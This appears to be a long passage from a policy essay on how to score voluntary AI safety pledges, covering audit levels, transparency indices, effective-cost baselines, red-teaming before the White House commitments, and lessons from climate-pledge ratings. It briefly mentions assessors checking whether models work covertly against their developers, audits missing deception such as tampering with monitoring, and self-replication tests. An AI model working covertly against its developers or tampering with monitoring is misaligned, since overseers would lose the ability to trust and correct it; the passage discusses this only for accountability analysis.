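| Level | Typical length | What auditors work from | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
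|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Outside access to several versions of a model, company statements, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some access to the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, computing records, staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
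| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Checks on the hardware, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

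Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they judged that auditors could already work at level 1 and, with some investment, reach level 2 by the middle of the year, while level 3 was at best very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of them work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. The levels are still useful because their definitions include what each kind of audit would miss.

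A level 1 audit would do little to verify the promise to secure weights, because the auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. Level 2 could uncover basic security failures, such as a written rule that staff ignore. Only level 3 auditors would directly verify every important part of the company's security. For the 20 percent promise, level 2 auditors would see records of how the company allocated its computing power and could catch careless accounting. But Brundage and colleagues warn that tracking computing power is technically hard and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to take such claims on trust.

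Inspection also creates a risk, because every auditor with access to the weights is one more insider. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored, company-issued devices, and that different auditors see different parts of the operation. If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, they want auditors to draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise a company could hide problems by refusing access.

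OpenAI has begun a limited version of private inspection. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organizations that study AI models, to place assessors inside the company. Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model did.

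The publication terms matter most for this scale. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Under these terms, OpenAI's claims about covert behavior could score 3, even though the public will never see most of the evidence.

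The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge, which he understands as promising the same access as employees. The assessors receive some of the internal resources that researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. That is enough to test a specific claim, but less useful for finding problems nobody has thought to ask about. The assessments initially focus on alignment and safeguards, so they will reveal little about the security of model weights.

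### Reports that companies write about themselves

Most of what the public knows about pledges comes from the companies' own reports. The G7 code of conduct, which grew out of the group's Hiroshima AI Process, has a standard form for these reports. Since February 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, has invited companies to answer the questionnaire, and it publishes their answers. The questions cover how companies apply the code in areas such as risk assessment, information security and governance.

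Participating companies answer the same questions, which makes it easier to compare them and to notice when one has avoided a question. But participation is voluntary, and the answers are the companies' own unaudited descriptions. A promise to file a report scores 2, since anyone can check whether the report was filed, while the practices described in it usually score 1.

Outsiders can check safety test results more easily if the company also publishes what they need to repeat the test, but few companies do. Four of the 13 developers in the 2025 Index tested their main model for risks before release and published the results with it, and only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Five named the outside organizations they had hired to evaluate risks. Google was not among them, the same omission that PauseAI complained about after the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

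### Whether disclosure is rising or falling

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret the drop as a loss of earlier progress. A decline is plausible, but the scores are not a reliable measure of its size, because the questions changed. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and only nine were the same as before. Some changes made points harder to earn. A company used to get credit for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

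The earlier rise had a similar weakness. In 2023 the researchers used only public information, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and credited anything new in them, which produced much of the improvement. In 2025 seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers collected the information for the other six themselves. Mistral, which submitted no report, dropped 37 points. Meta submitted one and still dropped 29, so missing reports cannot explain every fall.

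Better evidence comes from cases where a company stopped disclosing information it had disclosed before. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its 2024 model but not of its 2025 model, although it still had one of the highest scores. Fewer developers than before explain the stages of their model training.

Participation also fell, and the change in questions cannot fully explain the drop. Fourteen of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted in 2024 submitted reports, compared with seven of 23 the next year. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Microsoft, Nvidia, 01.AI and Baidu declined, while Stability AI and Zhipu did not respond. All of these except Baidu have signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or both, and so promised to report publicly on their models. Neither set of commitments requires a company to answer a questionnaire from university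 researchers, so refusing did not break any promise.

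## Effective cost: what a pledge adds to existing plans

The effective cost scale measures how much more a company must spend or give up to keep a promise than it would have anyway. For a bug bounty, this depends on whether the company would have run one without the pledge. Of the five scales, effective cost comes closest to what Downs and colleagues mean by depth.

### From nominal to effective cost

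The nominal cost of a provision is the full cost of the conduct it describes. Suppose a company promises to spend $10 million next year on testing its models for dangerous capabilities, but had already planned to spend $8 million. The nominal cost is $10 million, but the effective cost is $2 million.

Many promises apply only in certain situations, so the calculation has to allow for how likely each situation is:

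effective cost = Σ probability of the situation × (required cost − planned cost)

Σ adds up the results for every situation that could arise, counting any negative difference as zero. The required cost is what the company must spend or give up in a given situation to keep its promise, including lost sales. The planned cost is what it would have spent or given up on the same conduct without the promise.

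Suppose the same company also promises to halt a model if tests show it could help someone build a biological weapon. The chance of that test result is 5 percent, and a halt would cost $400 million in lost sales. Without the promise, the company would have released the model anyway. The expected cost of the promise is therefore 5 percent of $400 million, or $20 million. That is ten times the effective cost of the testing promise, although the company will probably never lose any of those sales.

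But the company could break its promise. If the only consequence were bad publicity that cost it $50 million, a company that cared only about money would release the model anyway. The expected cost of the promise would fall to 5 percent of $50 million, or $2.5 million.

| Promise | Nominal cost | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | $10 million | $2 million |
| Halt, if the company always keeps its word | $20 million expected | $20 million |
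| Halt, if breaking the promise costs $50 million | $20 million expected | $2.5 million |

The $2.5 million does not improve safety, because the company pays it for breaking the promise and still sells the dangerous model. If the bad publicity cost $500 million instead, the company would halt the model, and the full $20 million would count. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, a country likewise keeps a treaty only while it would lose more than it gained by cheating.

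Weak obligation therefore limits effective cost. A company that reserves the right to amend its promise can withdraw it openly, which usually harms the company less than breaking the promise would. When Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, it drew angry criticism but was not fined. Exceptions that a company judges for itself can reduce effective cost further. A company that promises to halt a model "if we consider it necessary" can keep its word by doing what it would have done anyway, so the effective cost may be zero even if a halt would be extremely expensive.

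The result also depends heavily on the 5 percent chance of a halt. At 1 percent, the pledge would cost $4 million, and at 20 percent, $80 million. A company that sets its own thresholds can lower this probability without changing the pledge's wording.

Negative differences count as zero because spending more than promised in one situation doesn't release a company from its promise in another. Suppose a second company would spend $12 million on testing in a normal year but only $3 million in a year when a competitor is about to launch first, which happens one year in five. If it promised to spend $10 million every year, it would have to spend an extra $7 million in each rushed year. The effective cost is a fifth of that, $1.4 million a year, even though the company would have spent an average of $10.2 million a year without the promise.

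The cost scale measures how far a promise moves a company from its plans, not whether the move is worthwhile. Google could have named the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for almost nothing, and the public would have learned something useful. A company could also spend heavily on tests that find nothing.

### The scale

Coders almost never have dollar figures, so the scale uses broad bands. The examples are invented and describe a company whose staff already test every model for a week before release.

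| Score | What the promise adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the company already does it or the law requires it | "Our staff will test every model before release." |
| 1 | A small addition to existing work | "We will also publish a summary of the results." |
| 2 | Substantial spending or a short delay | "We will give three outside teams a month to test every finished model before we release it." |
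| 3 | Could stop a leading model, or delay it long enough for competitors to overtake it | "We will not release a model if any of those teams can get it to help build a weapon." |

The same pledge can cost signatories very different amounts. Hiring three outside testing teams would be a minor expense for Google and a serious one for a startup, and a company that already hires them would pay nothing extra. Since both pledges mainly concern frontier models, coders score the cost to a typical leading developer and note which signatories' costs would differ.

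A promise scores 3 only if it has a realistic chance of stopping or delaying a model. Coders lower the score if the company can set the trigger so high that it will never apply.

### Five baselines

Coders also have to estimate the baseline, what the company would have done without the pledge. Analysts of climate pledges face the same difficulty. The five practical ways to estimate it can give very different results.

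Suppose a company spent $2 million on testing in 2021, $4 million in 2022 and $8 million in 2023, when it signed a pledge to spend $10 million in 2024.

| Baseline | Evidence | Spending without the pledge | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Spending in the year of signing | $8 million | $2 million |
| Trend | Spending doubled every year | $16 million | $0 |
| Published plans | A budget announced before signing | $9 million | $1 million |
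| Non-signatories | Spending by a similar company that did not sign | $5 million | $5 million |
| Law | The cost of legally required tests | $3 million | $7 million |

Downs and colleagues suggest the status quo and the trend as baselines for treaties. The status quo is usually the easiest to document, but using it assumes that the company would not have changed its practices without the pledge. In a fast-growing industry, this credits the pledge with improvements that would have happened anyway. It can also hide the effect of a pledge on a company that was about to cut its testing.

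Extending a trend allows for growth but fails when circumstances change abruptly, as they did for START when the Soviet Union collapsed. Downs and colleagues add that nobody would measure the depth of cooperation in NATO by comparing Germany's behavior during World War II with its behavior afterwards. AI companies have not changed that much, but a trend from the years when OpenAI was mainly a research laboratory is a poor guide to its behavior now that it sells a popular product. Frontier companies have also released few models, so a trend may rest on two or three cases.

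Published plans come closest to the definition of a baseline. They worked well for SALT II, where an analyst quoted by Downs and colleagues found "a remarkable compatibility" between the treaty's limits and both countries' projected weapons programs. AI companies publish much less about their future testing, and what they do publish is often too general to compare with a pledge.

Non-signatories are not a good comparison because companies do not sign at random. Wang and colleagues found that the first seven White House signatories scored 69 percent on average, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 42.5 percent. Both groups had at least fifteen months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing business practices. Companies that sign probably differ in the same way from companies that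 never do.

The comparison group of non-signatories can also disappear. Seamans's *Making Sense of Tech Companies' AI Commitments to the White House* named Apple and xAI as notable absentees in 2023, but each joined one of the two pledges the next year. Non-signatories may also copy the signatories, as White House officials openly hoped they would. A coder who compared the two groups would then underestimate the pledge's effect.

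The law sets a minimum baseline, since a company must obey it whether or not it signs a pledge. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, a 2023 commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that China had issued rules that January requiring labels on AI-generated media. A promise to label such media would therefore have scored 0 for a company covered by those rules. But companies often do more than the law requires. Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, noted that the United States still had no law specifically regulating AI. Using the law alone as the baseline would credit the White House pledge with any testing that American companies already did.

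A later law can require what companies have already promised. Now that California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, the Seoul promise to publish one adds little for those companies. Coders should therefore score a promise as of the date of signing and note any later law that requires the same thing.

In practice, the best default baseline is what the company had documented before it began negotiating the pledge. The baseline should never fall below what the law already required. If the other methods point to a different score, coders record the range of scores.

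### Red-teaming before the White House pledge

The White House commitment on red-teaming is a good test of these methods because one signatory, OpenAI, had already described its practice in detail. In July 2023, companies promised internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models within scope, with "significant attention" to five areas. Four months earlier, OpenAI had published the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes a system card describing the model's risks and how OpenAI tested for them.

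OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and engaged more than 50 of them. They had access to early versions of GPT-4 and to later ones with some safeguards in place, and OpenAI used their findings to decide what to fix. Its work already touched on all five of the White House areas:

| White House area | OpenAI's work on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Recruited experts in chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, and examined the spread of weapons |
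| Cyber capabilities | Found that GPT-4 could lower the cost of some steps in an attack, such as tricking people into giving access |
| System interaction and tool use | Included "interactions with other systems" among the risks it explored |
| Self-replication | Had the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, make a preliminary assessment, which concluded that GPT-4 probably could not yet replicate on its own |
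| Societal risks, such as bias | Found that GPT-4 could reinforce stereotypes about marginalized groups |

The match is not perfect, since the White House text mentions control of physical systems, which is more specific than OpenAI's general heading. OpenAI also described the red-teaming as "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks" and acknowledged that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries. But the pledge required neither a comprehensive evaluation nor a more diverse group of testers, so these weaknesses hardly affect the baseline.

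The promise therefore scores 0 for OpenAI on both the status quo and trend baselines. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the company had used outside red teams for frontier releases since its image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, including DALL-E 3, GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. OpenAI had no formal published plan, but the system card said that it was working on better evaluations, often with other research groups. The later tests could reflect either the pledge or an existing habit, so they cannot show that the pledge made a difference.

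Non-signatories offer little basis for comparison. Apple had not yet launched its generative AI product and xAI was a new startup, so neither had a comparable record. Using legal requirements as the baseline would wrongly count all of OpenAI's testing as an effect of the pledge.

OpenAI's record does not show what the other six original signatories were doing. Commentators at the time mostly agreed that internal testing was nothing new. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* made the same point and added that the pledge did not specify what the testing would involve or who would do it. Seamans, a management professor at New York University, wrote that the companies "surely already do testing". These are informed guesses,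 not findings from company records.

Commentators agreed less about whether outside testing was new. Seamans considered it the new part. Diamond (2023), in *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, reported for CNN that most of the companies already ran internal exercises, but that all of them had now committed to outside testers for the first time. According to the DeepLearning.AI commentary, many established companies already employed independent testers, and every commitment except watermarking was relatively easy to fulfill. White House officials conceded to CNN that some companies had already enacted some of the commitments, but argued that the package would raise standards overall.

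The officials were right that an industry-wide promise can change what lagging companies do, even if it changes nothing for the leader. The list of five areas was probably the largest addition. Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly shown by the end of 2024 that they red-teamed for all the listed risks. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported in mid-2024 that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-replication. If Meta had no plans to test directly for self-replication, the promise went beyond its existing plans, whether or not it complied.

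For a typical leading developer, internal red-teaming therefore scores 0, while outside testing and the full list of risks score 1. Extra testers and a few new tests cost very little compared with building a frontier model. The promise also doesn't require anything like the $400 million halt in the example, since a company could run every test, find serious problems and still launch on schedule without breaking it.

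### Companies that act early

A baseline taken at signing can miss changes that a company made because it expected the pledge. The White House commitments grew out of a meeting with AI executives in May 2023, according to Diamond, and the two sides then negotiated for months. If a company hired outside testers in June so that it could sign comfortably in July, a coder using its July practice as the baseline would wrongly conclude that the pledge added nothing to its plans. The Montreal Protocol raised the same doubt about baselines.

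Coders can reduce the problem by using a baseline from before the negotiations began. OpenAI started recruiting testers for GPT-4 nine months before the May meeting, so the meeting cannot have prompted that testing.

The Frontier Model Forum is harder to judge. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it five days after the White House announcement, in which they had promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety practices. Five days is too short to set up an industry body, so the companies must have started earlier. They may have prepared it because of the negotiations, or they may have already been planning it and promised something they were about to do anyway. The dates fit both explanations, but a status quo baseline would count the whole forum as an effect of the pledge.

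Companies may also act because they expect regulation in general rather than a particular pledge. The European Parliament passed its draft of the AI Act in June 2023, and the DeepLearning.AI commentary argued that growing demands for rules gave companies good reason to accept voluntary limits while trying to shape the mandatory ones. If a company would have improved its testing anyway to head off a law, the improvement belongs in the baseline. Otherwise, coders would count the effect of the threatened law as an effect of the pledge.

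### Companies that misstate their plans

Coders cannot simply ask companies what they would have done without the pledge. A company has reason to understate its earlier plans if it wants the pledge to seem to require more of it, and to exaggerate them if it wants to avoid further demands by claiming that it already does everything necessary. It could also delay an improvement it had already decided on, then announce it as a response to the pledge.

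Companies' progress reports list what they have done since signing, but they don't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done in the first year, and Wang and colleagues report that six answered. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), a summary of the review, concludes that companies were doing more red-teaming and watermarking, but that it was unclear whether they would have done so anyway. Four months later, Miller received detailed updates from six of the signatories and a general statement from Inflection. All of them reported internal and external testing.

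An advantage of the six-month reports that Wang and colleagues recommend is that companies would be asked directly what a pledge added to their existing plans. A company that has to name the specific tests it added because of a pledge takes a bigger risk than one that lists everything it does, since a former employee could contradict it. But outsiders would still have trouble checking the answer.

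Documents that a company wrote for another purpose before the negotiations are better evidence. OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, before the White House meeting, so it had no reason to understate its testing to make a later promise look generous. It did have reason to make its testing sound thorough, since it was launching a product. But the card gives dates, the number of experts and several unflattering findings, so it is more useful than a statement that the company takes safety seriously.

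### Practices that a company might have dropped

Even a promise to continue an existing practice can have an effective cost. A company that tests carefully today may want to stop when testing becomes inconvenient, and the promise may prevent it. The company that would spend only $3 million on testing in a rushed year is an example.

Miller reported that several former insiders warned a Senate committee in the autumn of 2024 that investment and soaring valuations would undermine voluntary promises. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, said he resigned after the company cut back his team and he lost faith in its decisions. David Evan Harris said the civic integrity and responsible AI teams he had worked on at Meta no longer existed. A few weeks after the hearing, a funding round raised OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $157 billion. These witnesses were critics of their former employers,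 but staff cuts are a fairly concrete sign that companies do drop safety work.

Transformer, citing The Washington Post, reported that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week in 2024. A whistleblower said that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. This suggests that a company can continue to test its models but do less testing. However, the week of internal testing is not directly comparable with the outside testing of GPT-4, which began months before release, and OpenAI used outside testers for GPT-4o too.

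The White House pledge could not have prevented this, because it does not specify how long testing must last. It might stop a company from abolishing its red team, but the company could still give the team only a week to test. In the rushed year of the earlier example, the company planned to spend $3 million on testing. A promise to spend $10 million would therefore cost it an additional $7 million, while a promise to "test our models" would cost it nothing because the planned spending would already satisfy it.

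Coders should raise a score from 0 to 1 only if there is some evidence that the company might drop the practice and if the pledge's wording would stop it from doing so. A promise to keep using outside testers for every major release could meet both conditions. The same argument applies to companies that had safety frameworks before Seoul. Promising to publish one required little of them at the time but may make the framework harder to withdraw.

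## Methods for rating climate pledges, and which of them transfer

Climate analysts have been estimating for more than a decade what voluntary pledges add to existing plans. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own pledge to limit greenhouse gas emissions, much as each Seoul signatory writes its own thresholds, and faces no penalty for missing it. But governments have emissions records that go back decades, and they have agreed on a limit to global warming. AI companies have nothing equivalent, so coders can borrow only some of the climate methods.

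### Rating a national target

Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* explains one of the best-known ratings of national climate pledges. It starts from the Paris Agreement's aim of limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels and estimates what that requires of a country in two ways. A modelled domestic pathway shows how far emissions would fall inside the country if the world made its cuts wherever they were cheapest. A fair share estimate shows what the country should contribute, given that the agreement expects richer countries to do more. A poor country's modelled pathway may include steep cuts that it could not afford without help, while its fair share might let its emissions grow for a time.

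The analysts then rate the parts of the country's climate effort separately:

| Part | What analysts rate | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Emissions if the government fully carries out its current policies | Domestic pathway for most developed countries, fair share for most developing ones |
| Domestic or internationally supported target | Promised cuts inside the country, with foreign support if it needs it | Domestic pathway |
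| Fair share target | Promised cuts with the country's own resources, at home or abroad | Fair share |
| Climate finance | Money for cutting emissions in other countries | Fair share |

Each part receives one of five ratings, from "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible" down to "Critically insufficient". Most of the ratings correspond to the warming that would result if every country acted the same way. An "Insufficient" target corresponds to 2 to 3°C, and a "Critically insufficient" one to more than 4°C.

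Finally, the analysts average the target ratings and then average the result with the policy rating. A country that falls between two categories gets the worse one. Suppose a country without a climate finance rating has an "Almost sufficient" domestic target and a "Highly insufficient" fair share target. Its target ratings average to "Insufficient". If its policies are "Highly insufficient", the overall result falls between "Insufficient" and "Highly insufficient", so the analysts rate the country "Highly insufficient".

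Climate Action Tracker also assesses promises to reach net zero emissions, usually by mid-century, but leaves them out of the overall rating because near-term efforts will decide whether countries keep them. When the project began in 2009, it rated only targets, and only against fair shares. *Redefining climate action* explains that emissions have kept rising since then, and that a fair share can allow some countries to keep emitting at high levels when every country now needs to start cutting.

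These ratings measure ambition rather than depth. A country whose emissions were already falling fast could earn the top rating for a target that changes nothing. The method is closer to defining depth as the share of the possible gains that an agreement captures, a definition that Downs and colleagues set aside as too difficult to calculate. Climate analysts can attempt the calculation because governments have agreed on a temperature limit, which models can translate into emissions for each country.

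### Comparing pledges with current policies

The UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) annual Emissions Gap Report comes closer to measuring depth. It projects emissions if governments only carry out their existing policies, and again if they also keep their pledges, then compares both projections with what the temperature goal requires.

According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the 2026 edition concludes that the world will now exceed 1.5°C at least temporarily. To keep the excess as small as possible, emissions would have to fall by 18 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035. Current pledges, fully implemented, would cut them by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035, relative to 2025.

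*UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) reports that current policies could lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that warming would reach 2.6°C if governments kept their pledges and then continued with similar efforts. The pledges would therefore lower warming by about 0.2°C compared with current policies. This difference is the closest climate policy comes to a single figure for the depth of the pledges.

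A year earlier, the pledges seemed likely to reduce warming by more. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected 2.8°C of warming under current policies and 2.3 to 2.5°C under the pledges. In NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*, a co-author of the 2026 edition attributes the worse outlook to the United States' formal withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. After the withdrawal, UNEP replaced the American pledge in its calculations with a projection of American policies. This is also the main reason the gap between pledges and policies narrowed, since there was otherwise little progress in bringing policies into line with pledges.

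The gap between promise and conduct can shrink because conduct improved or because someone withdrew a promise. Similarly, when Anthropic narrowed its promise to pause, it became less likely to break its word but no more careful.

### When a target requires nothing new

Suppose a country emits 500 million tonnes a year and pledges to reach 460 million by 2035, but its existing policies will bring emissions down to 430 million by then. The country could abandon some of those policies and still keep the pledge. According to GreentechLead's *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, a trade-press summary of the UNEP report, some G20 members' new targets for 2035 are less ambitious than their current policies.

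China's promise that its carbon dioxide emissions will peak before 2030 is a real example of this. The 2025 UNEP report estimated that they would probably peak around 2025 and then fall by up to 1.4 billion tonnes by 2030, mainly because China was building renewable energy so quickly. If that is right, China could let its emissions rise for several more years and still keep the promise, so the promise now requires nothing beyond existing policies. Some of its other targets do require more. The peak is also uncertain, since preliminary figures show that emissions rose in 2025.

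But a promise that requires nothing today may have required a lot when the government made it. China announced the target in 2020 and has added a great deal of wind and solar power since. If the target contributed to that construction, a comparison with current policies includes the target's own effect in the baseline. UNEP's method works well for measuring how much work remains, but to measure depth, coders need the policies from the time of the promise, as they do for AI pledges.

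Adding up scores can hide shortfalls if overachievement offsets them. UNEP estimates that the G20 will miss its 2030 pledges by about 2 billion tonnes, but by up to 4 billion if countries that beat their targets don't offset those that miss. For example, if one country misses its target by 20 million tonnes and another beats its target by 10 million, together they miss by 10 million, but the first country still has 20 million tonnes of cuts to make. The formula for effective cost counts negative differences as zero to prevent this offsetting.

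According to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN "Emissions Gap Report 2025"*, seven G20 members will probably meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, while nine are off track or uncertain. The seven targets are not all shallow, because a few countries brought theirs within reach by adopting new policies.

### Scoring whether governments will keep their promises

UNEP's projection for pledges assumes that governments keep them. Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues, in *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, published in Science in 2023, asked how much of the promised improvement would survive if people believed only the more credible promises. They assessed 35 net-zero targets on three points:

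- whether the target is legally binding
- whether a credible policy plan guides its implementation
- whether current policies will already reduce emissions over the next decade

Each target then received a rating of higher, lower or much lower confidence. The European Union did well on all three criteria and received a higher confidence rating. About 90 percent of the targets received one of the two lower ratings. edie, a sustainability news site, reported that only 12 of the 35 targets were legally binding.

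Rogelj and colleagues then projected warming under increasingly trusting assumptions:

| Promises that governments keep | Median warming |
|---|---|
| None beyond current policies | 2.6°C |
| Higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C |
| Lower-confidence targets as well | 2.0°C |
| All net-zero targets | 1.9°C |
| All net-zero targets and all 2030 pledges | 1.7°C at its peak |

The higher-confidence targets reduce warming by only 0.2°C, and most of the remaining reduction depends on targets the researchers have little confidence in.

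A credible target may be easy to meet. Falling emissions raise a country's confidence score even if they are falling because factories closed rather than because of the target. Rogelj and colleagues recognize this tension between credibility and ambition, and do not blame governments for setting targets before they have the policies to meet them. They write, "There is no additional ambition in setting targets whose achievement is a foregone conclusion". Coders who used credibility to measure depth would give high scores to promises to do what was going to happen anyway.

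Another way to judge credibility is to ask people who know the governments. Between September 2020 and January 2021, researchers surveyed 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries. Respondents rated how ambitious their own country's pledge was relative to its economic strength, and how confident they were that the country would keep it. They also rated some other major emitters. In the ranking, published by UC San Diego, Europe came first on both counts, and the United States and Brazil came last for credibility.

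The survey bears on Downs and colleagues' expectation that demanding promises without enforcement would be rare or broken. Respondents thought that the countries with the boldest pledges were also the most likely to keep them. But when the researchers measured ambition against an independent estimate of what each country must do to limit warming to 1.5°C, instead of relying on respondents' views of it, more ambitious pledges were less credible.

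The reversal supports Downs and colleagues more than the original result does. The same people rated both ambition and credibility, so respondents who thought well of their government may have given it high marks for both. Loyalty or inside knowledge also affected the answers. Negotiators were much more optimistic than scientists about their own countries, but the difference shrank or disappeared when both groups judged other countries.

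*Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges* (Fransen and Meckling, 2026) draws on interviews with 40 policymakers and experts to identify why governments make pledges. Most of the reasons, such as gaining status, setting a standard for others and binding future governments, encourage stronger pledges. But concern about credibility can lead a government to choose a lower target that it is less likely to miss. Ratings that only penalize broken pledges could therefore make pledges shallower.

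*Global implications of uncertainty in China's climate policy delivery* notes that studies still share no standard framework for scoring credibility. An earlier framework from LSE used eight factors, including a government's record of keeping climate promises and whether it had reversed its policies before. Climate coders have had years to agree on a standard, so coders of AI pledges should expect the same disagreements.

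### Company targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets are the closest parallel to AI pledges, because companies also make them voluntarily and can withdraw them. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) checks companies' targets against its own criteria and publishes the ones it approves. Approval is mainly a judgment of the target, so it provides little evidence about whether the company will meet that target. The NewClimate Institute, a research organization, publishes the Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor, which examines large companies' plans in more detail and rates their transparency separately from their integrity. The institute argues that companies win recognition for impressive targets that may contain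 loopholes or depend on questionable accounting, while few people check whether the companies deliver. It makes this criticism even of companies whose targets the SBTi has approved.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, a January 2025 paper in Nature Climate Change, shows what can happen when nobody checks whether firms meet their targets. It examines the outcomes of targets that 1,041 firms had set for 2020. CarbonCopy, a climate news site, reports that 9 percent of the firms missed their targets and that the targets of another 31 percent disappeared.

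Roughly 60 percent of the firms met their targets, 9 percent missed them, and the results for the other 31 percent are unknown. Counting only firms with a known result gives a success rate of 87 percent, while treating unknown results as failures gives 60 percent. The true rate may lie in between, because a company could meet a target and not report it, but companies have more reason to publicize success than failure.

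Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports, for example, that the airline Finnair's 2020 target was missing from its financial statements in 2020. The company had instead set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. Anyone who read only the latest documents would have thought the company ambitious without learning that it had broken a promise.

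### What coders of AI pledges can borrow

Coders of AI commitments can copy climate raters' practice of scoring ambition, plans and follow-through separately. The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below set thresholds is ambitious, but some signatories' safety frameworks set no conditions for halting deployment, and outsiders have little evidence of whether companies would follow through. A combined score would hide that the weaknesses are in the plans and the evidence.

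Some corporate climate targets have vanished, which is an equally good reason to keep a register of AI promises. It would record each promise's original wording, its date, any deadline, and whether the company kept, missed, postponed, replaced or withdrew it. METR's list of framework versions already supplies some of this. The register would show the 2023 wording of OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its computing power next to the broader versions that came later, and would list Anthropic's promise to delete model weights as withdrawn. Somebody has to start the register when companies make their promises, because a company can remove old pages from its website.

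Published scoring rules also transfer to AI. Readers of the Climate Action Tracker can see why a country received its rating and dispute a particular step, and Wang and colleagues made this possible for their scores of the White House signatories. A survey of experts would work for AI too, since it needs no emissions data or models. The climate survey is a reason to ask employees about other companies as well as their own, but few people know several AI companies from the inside.

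The Climate Action Tracker's ratings of "sufficient" and "insufficient" do not transfer, because they depend on the 1.5°C limit. Governments and AI companies have not agreed on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, and there is no accepted model for estimating how much a company's testing reduces that risk. Coders can still compare a company with its own past, with its competitors or, as Stelling and colleagues did, with practice in other industries, but these comparisons do not show whether the company is doing enough.

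Modelled baselines do not transfer either. *Global emissions and temperature* describes how the Climate Action Tracker can use business-as-usual projections for countries it does not assess individually. Those projections draw on long records for many countries. A frontier developer may have released only a few comparable models, so an equivalent forecast of its safety testing would be little more than a guess. Even the climate projections are very uncertain. Rogelj and colleagues estimate that current policies could lead to anywhere from about zero to 90 billion tonnes of emissions in 2100, depending on how governments continue them.

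### A common unit for AI pledges

Much of climate analysts' work depends on a common unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted. Analysts use published factors to convert other gases into carbon dioxide equivalents, so they can add a cut in methane from farms to a cut in emissions from coal. They can also estimate many emissions from fuel use, which makes them harder for a government to hide.

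The share of computing power that a company devotes to safety is a possible measure for AI, since it is a number and companies have already made promises in that form, but it can rank companies differently from the amount. If one company gives 5 percent of its 100,000 chips to safety research and another gives 20 percent of its 10,000, the first uses 5,000 chips and the second only 2,000. Companies also decide what counts as safety research, as OpenAI did with its 20 percent promise. And if a company uses its chips on a method that doesn't work, the risk stays the same.

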